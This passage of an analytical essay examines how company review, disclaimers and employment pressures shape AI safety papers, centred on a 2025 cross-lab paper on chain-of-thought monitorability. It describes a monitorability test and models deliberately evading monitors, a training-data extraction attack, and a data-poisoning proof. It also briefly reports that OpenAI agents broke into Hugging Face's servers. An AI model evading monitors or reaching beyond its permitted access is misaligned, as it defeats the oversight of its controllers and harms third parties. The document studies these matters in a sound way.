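Companies have other reasons to keep reasoning private. Davies and Bearman mention that competitors could train their own models on it and that it sometimes contains dangerous information. Korbak and colleagues mention neither reason when they explain their choice. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how outsiders could verify what AI systems do, Anthropic offered customers a mode that returned the raw chain of thought, while OpenAI exposed only summaries. Google displayed the full reasoning in one of its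 consoles but not to customers' software. If the companies differed in a similar way in July 2025, a recommendation either to show reasoning or to hide it would have criticised some company's product. Rivals' refusals overlap least in that situation, because each company has reason to reject different wording. But a description of products in 2026 can't establish what the companies did a year earlier, and the authors may simply have disagreed about whether users' reports would be worth the risk.

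OpenAI soon gave firmer advice on its own. In August 2025, within weeks of the joint paper, it released two models that anyone could download, with their full chains of thought. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) tells developers who build on these models not to show users the unfiltered reasoning. OpenAI, which had the second-largest group of authors on the joint paper, thus already had a view on a closely related question. But this was practical advice about two products whose reasoning could contain invented material, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewers had kept a general recommendation out of the joint paper.

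### What some of the same authors wrote for one company

If approval by several companies weakens a text, the same people should write more firmly when only one company has to approve. The April 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues is a useful comparison because nine of the eleven Google DeepMind researchers on the July paper also worked on it, as did Vlad Mikulik, who had moved to Anthropic by July. Shah and colleagues write that "we should aim" to choose designs whose reasoning is easier to understand, because this makes systems easier to oversee. That wording gives a direction, while the July paper's "consider" does not.

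They also hedge at the end of the same section. They write that readable reasoning "could be costly in terms of performance" and that researchers need to do more work to understand how much performance would be lost. They say only that developers "may want to avoid" using a monitor as a training signal. Many of the same people, when they had one company's reviewers to satisfy, were a little firmer about the aim and about as uncertain about the loss of performance.

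The contrast is sharper with a Google DeepMind paper from October. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a particular test and recommends that developers run it before deploying a model. Two of its four authors, Scott Emmons and Rohin Shah, had worked on the July paper. In the test, a second language model reads the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems and scores it from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains every step a person would need to reach the answer). The researchers checked the grader by deliberately damaging good reasoning, for instance by encoding it or deleting an important step, and the scores fell as they should.

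Emmons and colleagues could recommend a specific test because they had just built one, so their firmer wording may be due more to three months of research than to a shorter list of reviewers. They call the grader's instructions preliminary and warn that the test can't replace attempts to catch a model that is deliberately evading its monitor. The advice was also easy for Google, their employer, to accept because its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored above 99% on both measures. None of the other four models scored below 95% on either.

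OpenAI's statements about training differ more clearly from the joint text. In its August 2025 model card, the company reports that it put no direct optimisation pressure on the two models' reasoning. In a later OpenAI text on whether models can control what they write in their reasoning, Korbak, Carroll and Baker refer to the company's "ongoing commitment" not to apply such pressure to its frontier reasoning models. Korbak and Baker both co-wrote the July paper, which warned about the downsides of firm commitments. The two positions are compatible, since a company can adopt a rule for itself without thinking every developer should. It can also drop its own rule without asking anyone, while a joint recommendation would invite readers to judge six other companies by OpenAI's practice.

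These comparisons suggest that the joint paper was milder than what some of its authors wrote elsewhere, but they don't isolate the effect of review by several companies, because the single-company texts also went through review and differ from the joint paper in date and purpose. Joint publication doesn't always weaken the wording, either. The brief that the Frontier Model Forum issued for its member companies was firmer on training than the researchers' paper.

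Changing opinion is another complication. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, recall that when their team began empirical work on monitoring, the prevailing opinion they heard was that chains of thought were unfaithful and so effectively useless. They now see a "tentative industry consensus" that the chain of thought is important. In July 2025 the paper's authors were still trying to build that consensus, so they had reason to choose wording that sceptical colleagues could accept, even if no reviewer asked for it.

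### Evidence that would identify the cause

Dated drafts would help most in showing whether company review narrowed the text, particularly the versions each company received and returned. If an early draft included a recommendation that developers avoid architectures without readable reasoning, and the wording softened to "might consider" just after one company's review, that company's caution would be the likely cause. The reviewer's comment would still matter, because reviewers can make scientific points or present commercial worries as scientific ones.

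If the change followed a co-author's comment, researchers would need to know whose opinion the comment expressed. An objection from someone at Redwood Research or the UK AI Security Institute would suggest real disagreement, while the same objection from an OpenAI employee might be a personal view or a prediction of what OpenAI's reviewers would say.

Comparing drafts would reveal much less if "consider" was there from the start. Messages from before the first review might show whether the drafters chose the word because they were unsure or because they expected reviewers to object. Failing that, someone could ask the fifteen authors who worked outside the companies which wording they would have preferred. If most of them had wanted firmer recommendations and remembered dropping them to keep company authors on the paper, that would be good evidence of narrowing, even if no reviewer ever deleted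 a line.

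## Evidence that employer review changes research papers

For a few papers, nearly all from Google, journalists have seen drafts or internal messages showing what company reviewers wanted and what the authors then changed. The best examples come from Dave and Dastin's December 2020 Reuters story, which revealed Google's "sensitive topics" review. The reporters read at least one draft that they could compare with the published text.

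### Google's request for a positive tone

The draft was about recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people on services such as YouTube. Its authors wrote of "concerns" that this technology can promote disinformation, unfair results and too little diversity of content, and lead to political polarisation. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told them to strike a positive tone, but added that this didn't mean they should "hide from the real challenges". A researcher later wrote to the reviewers that the authors had removed all references to Google products from the draft, which had mentioned YouTube.

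The published paper, *What are you optimizing for?*, says the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". It credits no Google researchers, and Reuters could not find out why. Google declined to comment on the story.

The removal of the product names is the change most clearly due to review, because a researcher reported it to the reviewers in writing. The switch from dangers to benefits fits the manager's request, but nobody asked for those particular words in the messages that Reuters quoted. A paper about aligning recommender systems with human values might reasonably list those values. A reader of the published version could not know that the authors had once used YouTube as an example and, with no Google name on the paper, would not suspect that Google had reviewed it.

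A source told Dave and Dastin about a smaller change to a paper on using AI to understand a foreign language. At the request of company reviewers, the authors softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes. They still disclosed that they had used the product, and wrote in a separate sentence that their method included a step to "review and fix inaccurate translations". The edit made the mistakes harder to notice, but a careful reader can still infer them from the two sentences.

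### Legal risks in a paper by Google, OpenAI and Apple

The review of *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, an experimental paper, took more than 100 emails. Carlini (2020) announced the paper on Google's research blog, in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, as a collaboration with OpenAI, Apple and three universities.

The researchers tested whether an outsider could recover private text from a language model just by using it. They chose OpenAI's GPT-2, which was already public, gave it short prompts and collected a large amount of its output. They then looked for passages to which GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than a second, equally accurate model did, which suggests that the passage was in GPT-2's training data. Of 1,800 candidates, more than 600 were copies of training text, some containing people's names and contact details. In one test, the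 largest version of GPT-2 memorised ten times as much as a version with about a twelfth of the parameters. The researchers also recovered a page from a Harry Potter novel.

A person familiar with the matter said a draft described how such output could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. Dave and Dastin reported that the authors removed the discussion of legal risks after company reviews, and that Google then published the paper. Carlini doesn't mention copyright or European law in the blog post either, but calls these attacks "realistic threats" and warns that all large language models may share the weakness.

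The paper kept the experimental result, including its awkward implication for Google's own models. The deleted passage was a legal argument by computer scientists, which a company lawyer could reasonably question. But Google also had a financial interest in the deletion, because it was training language models on large amounts of web text. The legal issue was real, as copyright holders have since sued several AI developers over memorised text.

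Google's review determined what OpenAI, Apple and university researchers could say in the joint paper, but it didn't stop them from making the point elsewhere. That same month, four co-authors from outside Google discussed both copyright and European data protection law in *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?*, a post on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory. An author whose colleagues all work for the same company doesn't have that outlet. But someone who reads only the paper won't know to look for the post.

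Google responded to the wider complaints. At a staff meeting in early 2021, executives promised to change the review procedure before July as part of an effort to regain researchers' trust, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work*. Reuters had heard a recording of the meeting. The executives thereby accepted that the process had problems, but not necessarily that any particular edit was wrong.

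### A paper released without Google's approval

In January 2022, Google refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a university professor who also worked part-time for the company, publish a paper on the dangers of very large models. Google's reviewers asked for substantial changes. El Mhamdi refused to make them and released the paper through his university, the École Polytechnique. He resigned from Google in 2023, citing "research censorship" among his reasons. The New York Times reported the dispute that year in a story that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

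*SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), by El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), argues that a very large model cannot be both highly accurate and secure. High accuracy seems to require enormous amounts of text from ordinary users, some of whom may be fake accounts planting false material. *SoK* cites a proof that an attacker's power to cause a chosen error grows in proportion to *d* × *m* / *N*, where *d* is the number of parameters in the model, *m* the number of items the attacker planted and *N* the total number of training items. If a model has many more parameters than training items, a handful of planted items may be enough to cause the error. *SoK* concludes that security "demands a drastic reduction of performance".

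This version appeared in September 2022, while El Mhamdi still worked for Google. It lists the École Polytechnique as his only affiliation, and its abstract already calls for measures to slow the race toward ever larger models. After he left, the authors issued a revision as *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*. Its abstract makes much the same mathematical case but leaves out the call to slow down, so leaving Google doesn't seem to have freed him to write something stronger.

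That comparison can't show what the reviewers wanted, because El Mhamdi had rejected their changes before the first public version. The reviewers objected to the January draft, and the September version must differ from it somewhat, since it discusses the training data of PaLM, a language model that Google announced in April 2022.

A Google spokesman gave the Times a general statement about the company's commitment to responsible AI but did not address the paper. The reviewers may have had scientific objections, since a proof about a simplified learning problem doesn't automatically apply to a commercial model. But the Times reported that a presentation for executives later warned of similar privacy violations, so the company seems to have seen some basis for the concern.

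### DeepMind and the paper on ChatGPT

In an April 2025 story about stricter rules at Google DeepMind, the Financial Times reported that the company had blocked a study of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The study never came out. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says DeepMind did not want to appear "hostile". A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company does not block papers about security vulnerabilities, but publishes them under a responsible disclosure policy that gives the product's maker a chance to fix the flaw first.

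The two accounts may describe the same event, if a reviewer told the authors to wait for OpenAI and they took the delay for a refusal. DeepMind can also point to earlier practice. In November 2023, its researchers and several academics published a method of making ChatGPT repeat its training data, after giving OpenAI 90 days' notice. But that was well over a year before the Financial Times story, so it is weak evidence of how DeepMind applied its stricter rules. Without a title or a draft of the blocked paper, outsiders can't settle the matter.

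A reviewer who worries that a paper will look hostile to a rival has less reason to worry if the rival helped write it. The 2020 study also exposed a flaw in an OpenAI model, but OpenAI took part in it, and Carlini wrote that the team had "worked closely with OpenAI". Co-authors from rival companies might therefore make some findings easier to publish, even though more companies have to approve the text.

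According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), three former researchers said DeepMind was especially reluctant to share papers that made its Gemini model look worse than others. Their accounts describe a general pattern and don't identify any papers whose versions readers could compare.

### What the reported cases leave out

Press reports over-represent conflict, because employees have little reason to call a reporter about a reviewer who corrected an error or approved a paper in two days. The Reuters story also appeared the same month that Google and the researcher Timnit Gebru parted in a dispute over a different paper, when many of the company's researchers were angry and willing to talk.

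The three cases that Reuters found show that review sometimes changes the substance of a paper, but not how often. Google published about 200 papers on responsible AI that year, and three cases would be about 1.5% of them, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share that reviewers softened. Reuters found "at least" three cases and could find only those that somebody told it about. The 200 also exclude papers that the company blocked or that nobody wrote. The concentration on Google may reflect its size and its staff's willingness to talk more than unusually strict reviewers.

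### Central bank studies of their own policy

Economists have been able to compare many papers at once. After the 2008 financial crisis, several central banks bought huge quantities of government bonds and other assets to lower long-term interest rates, a policy known as quantitative easing (QE). Central bank staff and university economists have since estimated how much QE raised output and inflation. Because both groups study the same policy, a systematic difference between their estimates may be related to who employs them.

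*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of quantitative easing (QE) in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. Every central bank paper that estimated QE's effect on output found a statistically significant effect, compared with only about half of the academic papers. The central bank papers also reported larger effects on output and inflation, and used more positive language in their abstracts. Central bank researchers who reported larger effects on output later had more successful careers, and a survey of central banks found that bank managers were substantially involved in producing research.

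The difference doesn't prove that the central bank papers are wrong. Central bank economists may know the policy better or have better data, and academics have their own incentives, such as the attention they get for challenging an official view. The link with careers may exist because banks reward people for welcome results, or because able economists both get promoted and choose methods that detect larger effects.

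Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, criticised the original study's statistics. Weale had served on the Bank of England committee that decided on British QE. The study used ordinary least squares, which gives a few extreme estimates a lot of influence, especially in a sample of this size. When Weale and Wieladek gave the extreme estimates less weight, some of the differences lost statistical significance, but the finding about positive language held under every method they tried.

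Fabo and colleagues examined the extreme estimates and found no reason to give them less weight, since most came from influential central bank papers in respected journals. They also got supporting results from quantile regression, which is less sensitive to extreme values. Whether to give those papers full weight depends partly on the question. We may learn little about the typical staff economist from a few very high estimates, but those estimates matter a great deal if they shaped public beliefs about QE, as Fabo and colleagues argue they did.

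The result about language is the most useful one for judging company review, because it survived the criticism and because tone is also what the Google manager asked authors to change. But the study can't show whether the central bank authors wrote positively from the start or only after a manager read the draft. Central banks also don't suppress all criticism of their research. The European Central Bank published the 2021 study in its own working paper series, and three of the four authors had central bank affiliations.

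### Publication rights in clinical trials

Fabo and colleagues compare central banks that evaluate their own policies to drug companies that test their own drugs. In medicine, outsiders can sometimes see what control a company had over publication, because researchers must submit a detailed plan, called a protocol, to an ethics committee before starting a trial.

Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, used such protocols to study 647 randomised trials with industry involvement. Six ethics committees had approved the trials between 2000 and 2003. The protocols contained the following information about publication:

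| What the protocol contained | Trials | Share of the 647 |
|---|---|---|
| A company's right to review manuscripts or to disapprove them | 393 | 61% |
| An agreement without constraints on publication | 39 | 6% |
| A reference to a separate agreement that the researchers could not obtain | 24 | 4% |
| No mention of a publication agreement | 191 | 30% |

The researchers then looked at 268 published trials for which they knew the terms of the agreement. The journal articles for 197 of them (74%) did not mention the agreement. In 25 cases, the authors' statements suggested that they had been free to publish, but 18 of the corresponding protocols contained restrictions.

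These figures measure companies' rights, and a company with a right to object may never use it. The largest group combines companies that could only read a manuscript with companies that could reject it. The trials are also more than twenty years old, so current contracts may differ. The study is stronger evidence about disclosure. Most readers could not have learned from these articles that a company had reviewed the text or had the right to.

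Readers of AI papers are usually worse off, because no ethics committee holds a copy of the review terms. METR is an exception because it describes what a company could redact or veto.

### Influences that need no reviewer

Company papers can start to differ from independent ones long before a reviewer sees a draft. Managers choose which projects to fund, and Google's early consultations on sensitive topics may have ended other projects. Comparing drafts will miss this influence, and comparing published results, as in the QE comparison, can't separate it from the effects of review.

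Career incentives can influence research even when managers don't interfere with the topic or the text. Publications help researchers find their next job, and one researcher told the Financial Times that not being allowed to publish was a "career killer", according to ITdaily. A researcher who has lost six months to a disputed paper may choose an easier subject next time. If a company also promotes people whose findings suit it, as the QE study suggests central banks may do, ambitious employees can work out which findings it prefers without an editor's instructions.

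Employees may also keep quiet because they fear legal trouble. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that many DeepMind employees in London had to sign a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the company, as a condition of employment. Dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause. They didn't know whether Google would enforce it or legally could, but one said its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The clause isn't part of the review of research papers, but an employee who worries about it might leave a criticism out of a draft.

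People who dislike the constraints can leave, which changes who writes the company's later papers. Nicholas Carlini, who had announced the training-data study for Google in 2020, left DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 after seven years. Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that a lot had changed in that time, including the merger of his old group, Google Brain, into DeepMind. According to a summary of *Career Update*, he left partly because of friction over publishing. If the researchers most willing to argue with reviewers leave first, a company may have fewer disputes over time while its papers become more cautious.

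### How far this applies to AI safety papers

Employees of central banks, drug companies and AI developers all sometimes evaluate something their employer wants to succeed. The QE result makes it reasonable to expect AI companies' papers about their own products to be friendlier in tone than independent papers on the same products, but it doesn't provide a number to correct for this. Economists could measure the difference in QE research because dozens of papers estimated the same quantity. AI safety papers seldom do, and a position paper may not estimate anything.

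Rivalry also makes a cross-lab paper different from a central bank's study of its own policy. Co-authors from OpenAI and Google have no reason to accept flattering sentences about each other's products, so bias in favour of one company's product should be weaker in a joint paper. Bias in favour of interests that the companies share, such as avoiding expensive obligations or lawsuits over training data, would remain. Co-authors from universities and nonprofits can resist it, or publish a deleted passage elsewhere as the Berkeley bloggers did, but only if they know about the deletion and no access agreement forbids them to mention it.

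In the Google papers whose changes Reuters described, the reviewers seem to have left the experimental results unchanged. The authors changed the tone, the product names and the discussion of what the results might mean legally. An experimental paper can keep its main finding after such edits, but a position paper could lose much of its value.

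## What a personal-capacity disclaimer does and does not say

Authors usually say that the views in a joint paper are their own, even though companies may have asked for changes to it. Korbak and colleagues write on the first page of their July 2025 paper on chain of thought that it represents "the views of the individual authors and not necessarily of their affiliated institutions". A statement like this about whose views a paper represents is a disclaimer. Authors who use one are writing in a personal capacity, for themselves and not for their employers, even though the byline names the employers.

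### Three claims that readers run together

A reader could take a disclaimer to mean any of the following:

- the employer doesn't hold these views, or doesn't necessarily hold them;
- the employer didn't approve the text;
- not every author endorses every part of the text.

A company's approval of a paper, its agreement with the paper, and agreement among the paper's authors can each exist without the others. A company can approve a paper because its reviewers found no secrets in it, even if it disagrees with the paper. It can also agree with a paper that none of its staff reviewed. Authors can disagree with each other about a recommendation whatever their employers think.

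A disclaimer that a paper does not represent an employer's views suggests that the employer disagrees or has no position. Saying that the paper does "not necessarily" represent those views is true even if the employer agrees with every word. This wording is convenient for a paper with authors at seven companies because nobody has to find out each company's position.

Korbak and colleagues make only this weak claim about their employers' views. Their footnote doesn't mention company review or the possibility that some authors may reject parts of the paper. If anything, it implies that they all accept the whole paper, since it presents the contents as the authors' views.

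Brundage and colleagues did almost the reverse in their 2020 report on how to check AI developers' claims. According to their authorship note, a listed author may have written or reviewed only one section, or contributed through a workshop, so authorship "does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report". The five lead authors are an exception, but the other fifty-four, including all five Google employees, may each reject some of the ten recommendations. A reader therefore can't cite the report as evidence that anyone at Google supported its proposed task force on outside audits. The note doesn't mention the employers' views.

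Other cross-lab papers combine the two. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has a note that authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by any author's organisation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the inner workings of AI models, and its authors included Anthropic and Google DeepMind staff. It goes further, describing itself as a synthesis that doesn't necessarily reflect the views of any individual author or institution. Taken literally, this allows it to include claims that none of its authors believe.

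| Paper | Employers' views | Employers' approval | Authors' endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only the five lead authors endorse everything |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Authorship implies no endorsement by employers | Not mentioned | Authors may reject some claims |
| Sharkey and colleagues, 2025 | Not necessarily the employers' views | Not mentioned | Not necessarily any author's views |
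| Korbak and colleagues, 2025 | Not necessarily the employers' views | Not mentioned | The views are the authors' own |

None of these notes states whether an employer approved the text. Someone who reads "the views of the individual authors" may well conclude that no company had a say in the wording, which is usually wrong when the authors' employers require publication approval.

### Four hard cases

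A paper that has passed company review can still give its authors' own views. If the reviewers removed one confidential number, the argument is still the authors' own. If the reviewers demanded a milder recommendation and the authors gave way, the published recommendation is one they were willing to sign, but it may not be what they think. The footnote in the July 2025 paper would be true in either case.

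Authors may also write during paid hours and use company data. Under US copyright law, the employer generally counts as the author of what employees write as part of their jobs, so a company could own a paper that supposedly contains only its employees' opinions. It can own the text without agreeing with it. The data are a bigger problem, because if the company chose which test results its researchers could publish, it partly selected the evidence, even if they can call the interpretation their own.

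A disclaimer is less convincing when an author runs the department that the paper advises. The July 2025 paper asks developers to weigh monitorability when they train and release models, and its authors include OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who were partly advising themselves. Their signatures didn't make the advice company policy, since OpenAI also has a chief executive and a board. But if OpenAI later ignored the advice, outsiders could fairly ask whether Chen and Pachocki had changed their minds or been overruled.

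Eric Steinberger, another author, was chief executive of the start-up Magic. A chief executive can often turn a personal opinion into company policy by announcing it, so in his case the disclaimer mostly means that he hasn't done so. Ilya Sutskever, who had just become chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, endorsed the paper but wasn't an author. The footnote covers only "the individual authors" and their institutions, so strictly it doesn't apply to him or his company.

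Executives can make clear that they are signing for their companies. In September 2026, executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary safety pledge after meeting President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Trump called the pledge "morally binding". When an executive's role is less clear, the legal rule of apparent authority may make the company responsible for what others reasonably took the signature to mean.

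### The warnings of September 2026

Anthropic staff speaking in a personal capacity made much blunter statements that September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported some of what Coxon had said.

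Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, began a post by saying that he was writing in a personal capacity and not on behalf of the company. He then wrote that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction", and that more senior employees are more concerned. Readers can tell from the disclaimer that Anthropic didn't commission the post, but his claims are still about what companies, including Anthropic, and their staff believe. Readers also have reason to believe him largely because of his job, even though he wasn't speaking in that role.

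Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead and a co-author of the July 2025 paper, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that he "personally" put the chance above 10% within the next decade. The estimate is plainly his own, but "we" could mean the company, its employees or safety researchers in general. Hubinger also said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He is well placed to know that, so his statement is useful evidence even if he wasn't speaking for the company.

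Anthropic's staff gave warnings similar to those that OpenAI executives, including Sam Altman, had given days earlier, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Researchers also have bargaining power. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes "largely freewheeling policies" that let them criticise rivals and discuss the AI race on social media, and lists these policies among the perks that companies offer people who are very hard to replace. Tomek Korbak, by then at OpenAI, wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

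A company can withdraw a perk, though, and someone with less bargaining power than Korbak or Hubinger may never have had it.

### What still binds an author

An employee who writes in a personal capacity still has the same duty of confidentiality. Marks could give his opinion of the risks without revealing a secret, but the disclaimer would not have excused him for including an unpublished test result. Publication rules can also apply to work done at home, because companies often define them by subject. A researcher who studies monitoring at work may still need approval to write about it at the weekend.

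A former employee who seems free to speak may have signed an agreement that still makes criticism expensive. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI had threatened to take back stock options from departing employees who didn't cooperate with its exit agreements. Altman retreated from that policy after criticism.

A personal-capacity disclaimer doesn't fully protect an employer, because a plaintiff may be able to use an employee's statement against the company even if the employee had no permission to speak for it.

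### Which speech the law protects

Writing "in a personal capacity" at the top of a paper does little to protect an employee from dismissal. The First Amendment restrains the government, so it doesn't stop a private company from dismissing someone for an opinion. Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason that no contract or statute forbids. An employee who wants protection needs a statute that applies, and the main ones depend on what the employee said and to whom.

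The National Labor Relations Act protects employees, other than supervisors, who act together over pay or working conditions. Attacking the employer's product is riskier. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who handed out leaflets criticising their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. A paper about which AI architectures are safe looks more like those leaflets than a complaint about hours. Staff who jointly complained that they were afraid to report hazards at work would have a better case.

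Federal rules also bar companies from stopping people from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. This could matter at Anthropic and OpenAI because, as Nolan notes, both would have to disclose risks to investors before going public. An employee who thought a company was hiding a serious danger from investors could report it to the commission, but would not have the same protection for making the same point in a position paper.

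California has several further protections, including Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which covers employees who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency, or to someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. It wasn't designed for dangers that no law addresses. Current and former AI company employees complained about that gap in their June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which VentureBeat reprinted.

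California partly filled the gap in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But they have to report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. A cross-lab paper doesn't count because it is addressed to the public.

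Authors who recommend legislation may have stronger protection under a much older California law, which forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court ruled that these activities include advocating a cause. The law might therefore protect an engineer who spends a free evening urging lawmakers to make AI companies report their risks. The case for protection is weaker if the engineer writes the same thing as part of the job, and the law doesn't permit anyone to reveal trade secrets.

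### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had "parted ways" with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They were Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were first authors on the July 2025 paper. Wang co-wrote it while at the UK AI Security Institute and had been a lead author on the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues.

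According to Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the Wall Street Journal reported the narrower allegation that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give specific reasons. It has not published evidence that would let outsiders check the allegation.

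The three gave their side on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had done so.

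Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to prevent a loss of monitorability. The letter says he kept his managers informed, believed that senior people supported the work, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three deny leaking to The Information for its article on less monitorable architectures.

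OpenAI replied the next day that the three had violated "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The letter disputes that the policies were clear, at least for the Hugging Face investigation, because OpenAI was still writing the rules during the work. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three believe the company punished them for being outspoken.

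It is established that OpenAI dismissed the three and accused them of breaking its information rules, but not that they broke those rules or that this was the real reason for the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. The request added political pressure but no evidence about the company's motive.

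A disclaimer would not have helped the three, whichever side is right. If OpenAI is right, the dispute was about handling information, so a disclaimer about whose opinions they were expressing is irrelevant. If the three are right, the company punished people for their views even though it had let them say openly that those views were their own. The reporting laws may not help much either, because METR is neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI.

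The case matters for joint papers because writing one requires researchers to exchange drafts and arguments with people outside the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Without them, a cautious employee might decline to join the next joint paper, or join and say very little. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR. That had not happened by 16 November, when the company named METR as one of four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

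### A fuller disclosure

Authors could replace the usual sentence with a paragraph that deals separately with the employers' views, their review of the text and each author's support for it. For an invented paper with twenty authors, it might read:

> The authors from companies A, B and C wrote this paper during working hours and used only published data. All three companies reviewed the draft. A and B could remove confidential information but could not require other changes. C could also refuse to let its employees sign. A removed one figure about computing power. C asked for "should not release" in recommendation 3 to become "should consider whether to release", and the authors agreed to keep C's employees on the paper. B requested no changes. None of the companies has told the authors whether it agrees with the recommendations. All twenty authors endorse recommendations 1 and 2. Fourteen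 endorse recommendation 3 as printed, four prefer the original wording, and two oppose both versions. An appendix lists their names. The first two authors are responsible for the whole text.

With this paragraph, a reader would know that the mild wording of recommendation 3 came from a company, not from scientific doubt. The reader would also know that B's silence means little, because B could only ask for secrets to be removed.

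The sentence about data belongs there because a company can influence a paper without editing its text. In September 2026 Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face investigation. Citing the New York Times, the letter said OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit by METR and Redwood Research and provided data on only one week of the agents' operation. Readers would not have learned of that limit from a promise not to edit the auditors' conclusions.

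There are precedents for this. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks authors to describe a sponsor's role in the study, in writing the report and in the decision to submit it. OpenAI's protocols for its outside assessors have sections on conflicts of interest and publication. Companies could write down similar terms for their own employees' papers.

### Objections to disclosing more

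The companies would review the disclosure too, and C might refuse to let its employees sign a paper that described its request. METR has won the right to tell readers about redactions, but it has more bargaining power than an employee because companies want to benefit from its reputation for independence. The authors could instead say only that one company didn't allow them to describe its review, though C might object to that as well.

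Company lawyers would have a stronger objection. A published record that a company had softened a safety warning would help anyone suing it, and describing a lawyer's advice could weaken the company's right to keep that advice confidential. Reviewers might then make their requests by phone, or reject papers they would otherwise have edited. The disclosure could leave readers with fewer papers and no better knowledge of how review works.

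Readers might also treat every listed change as censorship, even corrections from company reviewers who are good scientists. Authors could avoid some of this by listing only the changes they made solely to get approval. Deciding which changes those were would be awkward, especially when an author had come to agree with the reviewer.

The list of endorsements would show managers which employees wanted restrictions on their own company's products, a risk that the OpenAI dismissals make easier to appreciate. Publishing totals by company would protect people at Google DeepMind, which had eleven authors on the July 2025 paper, but Meta had only one, so its total would reveal his answers. Totals for the whole paper would be safer and would still show whether a recommendation had broad support. Collecting 123 answers, from forty-one authors on three recommendations, would be far less work than seven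 company reviews.

Even an honest disclosure would leave out sentences that authors never wrote because they expected an objection. Readers also can't assume that every disclosure is honest, since Kasenda and colleagues found medical articles that suggested their authors had been free to publish even though the trial protocols contained publication restrictions.

These objections apply mostly to the lists of changes and names, and much less to stating what each employer had the power to do. A statement such as "Company C could require changes to this paper" reveals no secret and exposes no dissenting employee, and it would correct the mistaken impression that a personal-capacity disclaimer means nobody else had a say.

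## Authors who withdraw, lose their names or sign anonymously

Even if a paper described every employer's powers, readers would learn only about the authors who stayed on it. When a company objects to a sentence and the drafters keep it, the company's researchers may have to withdraw from the paper, and the byline usually doesn't show that they were involved.

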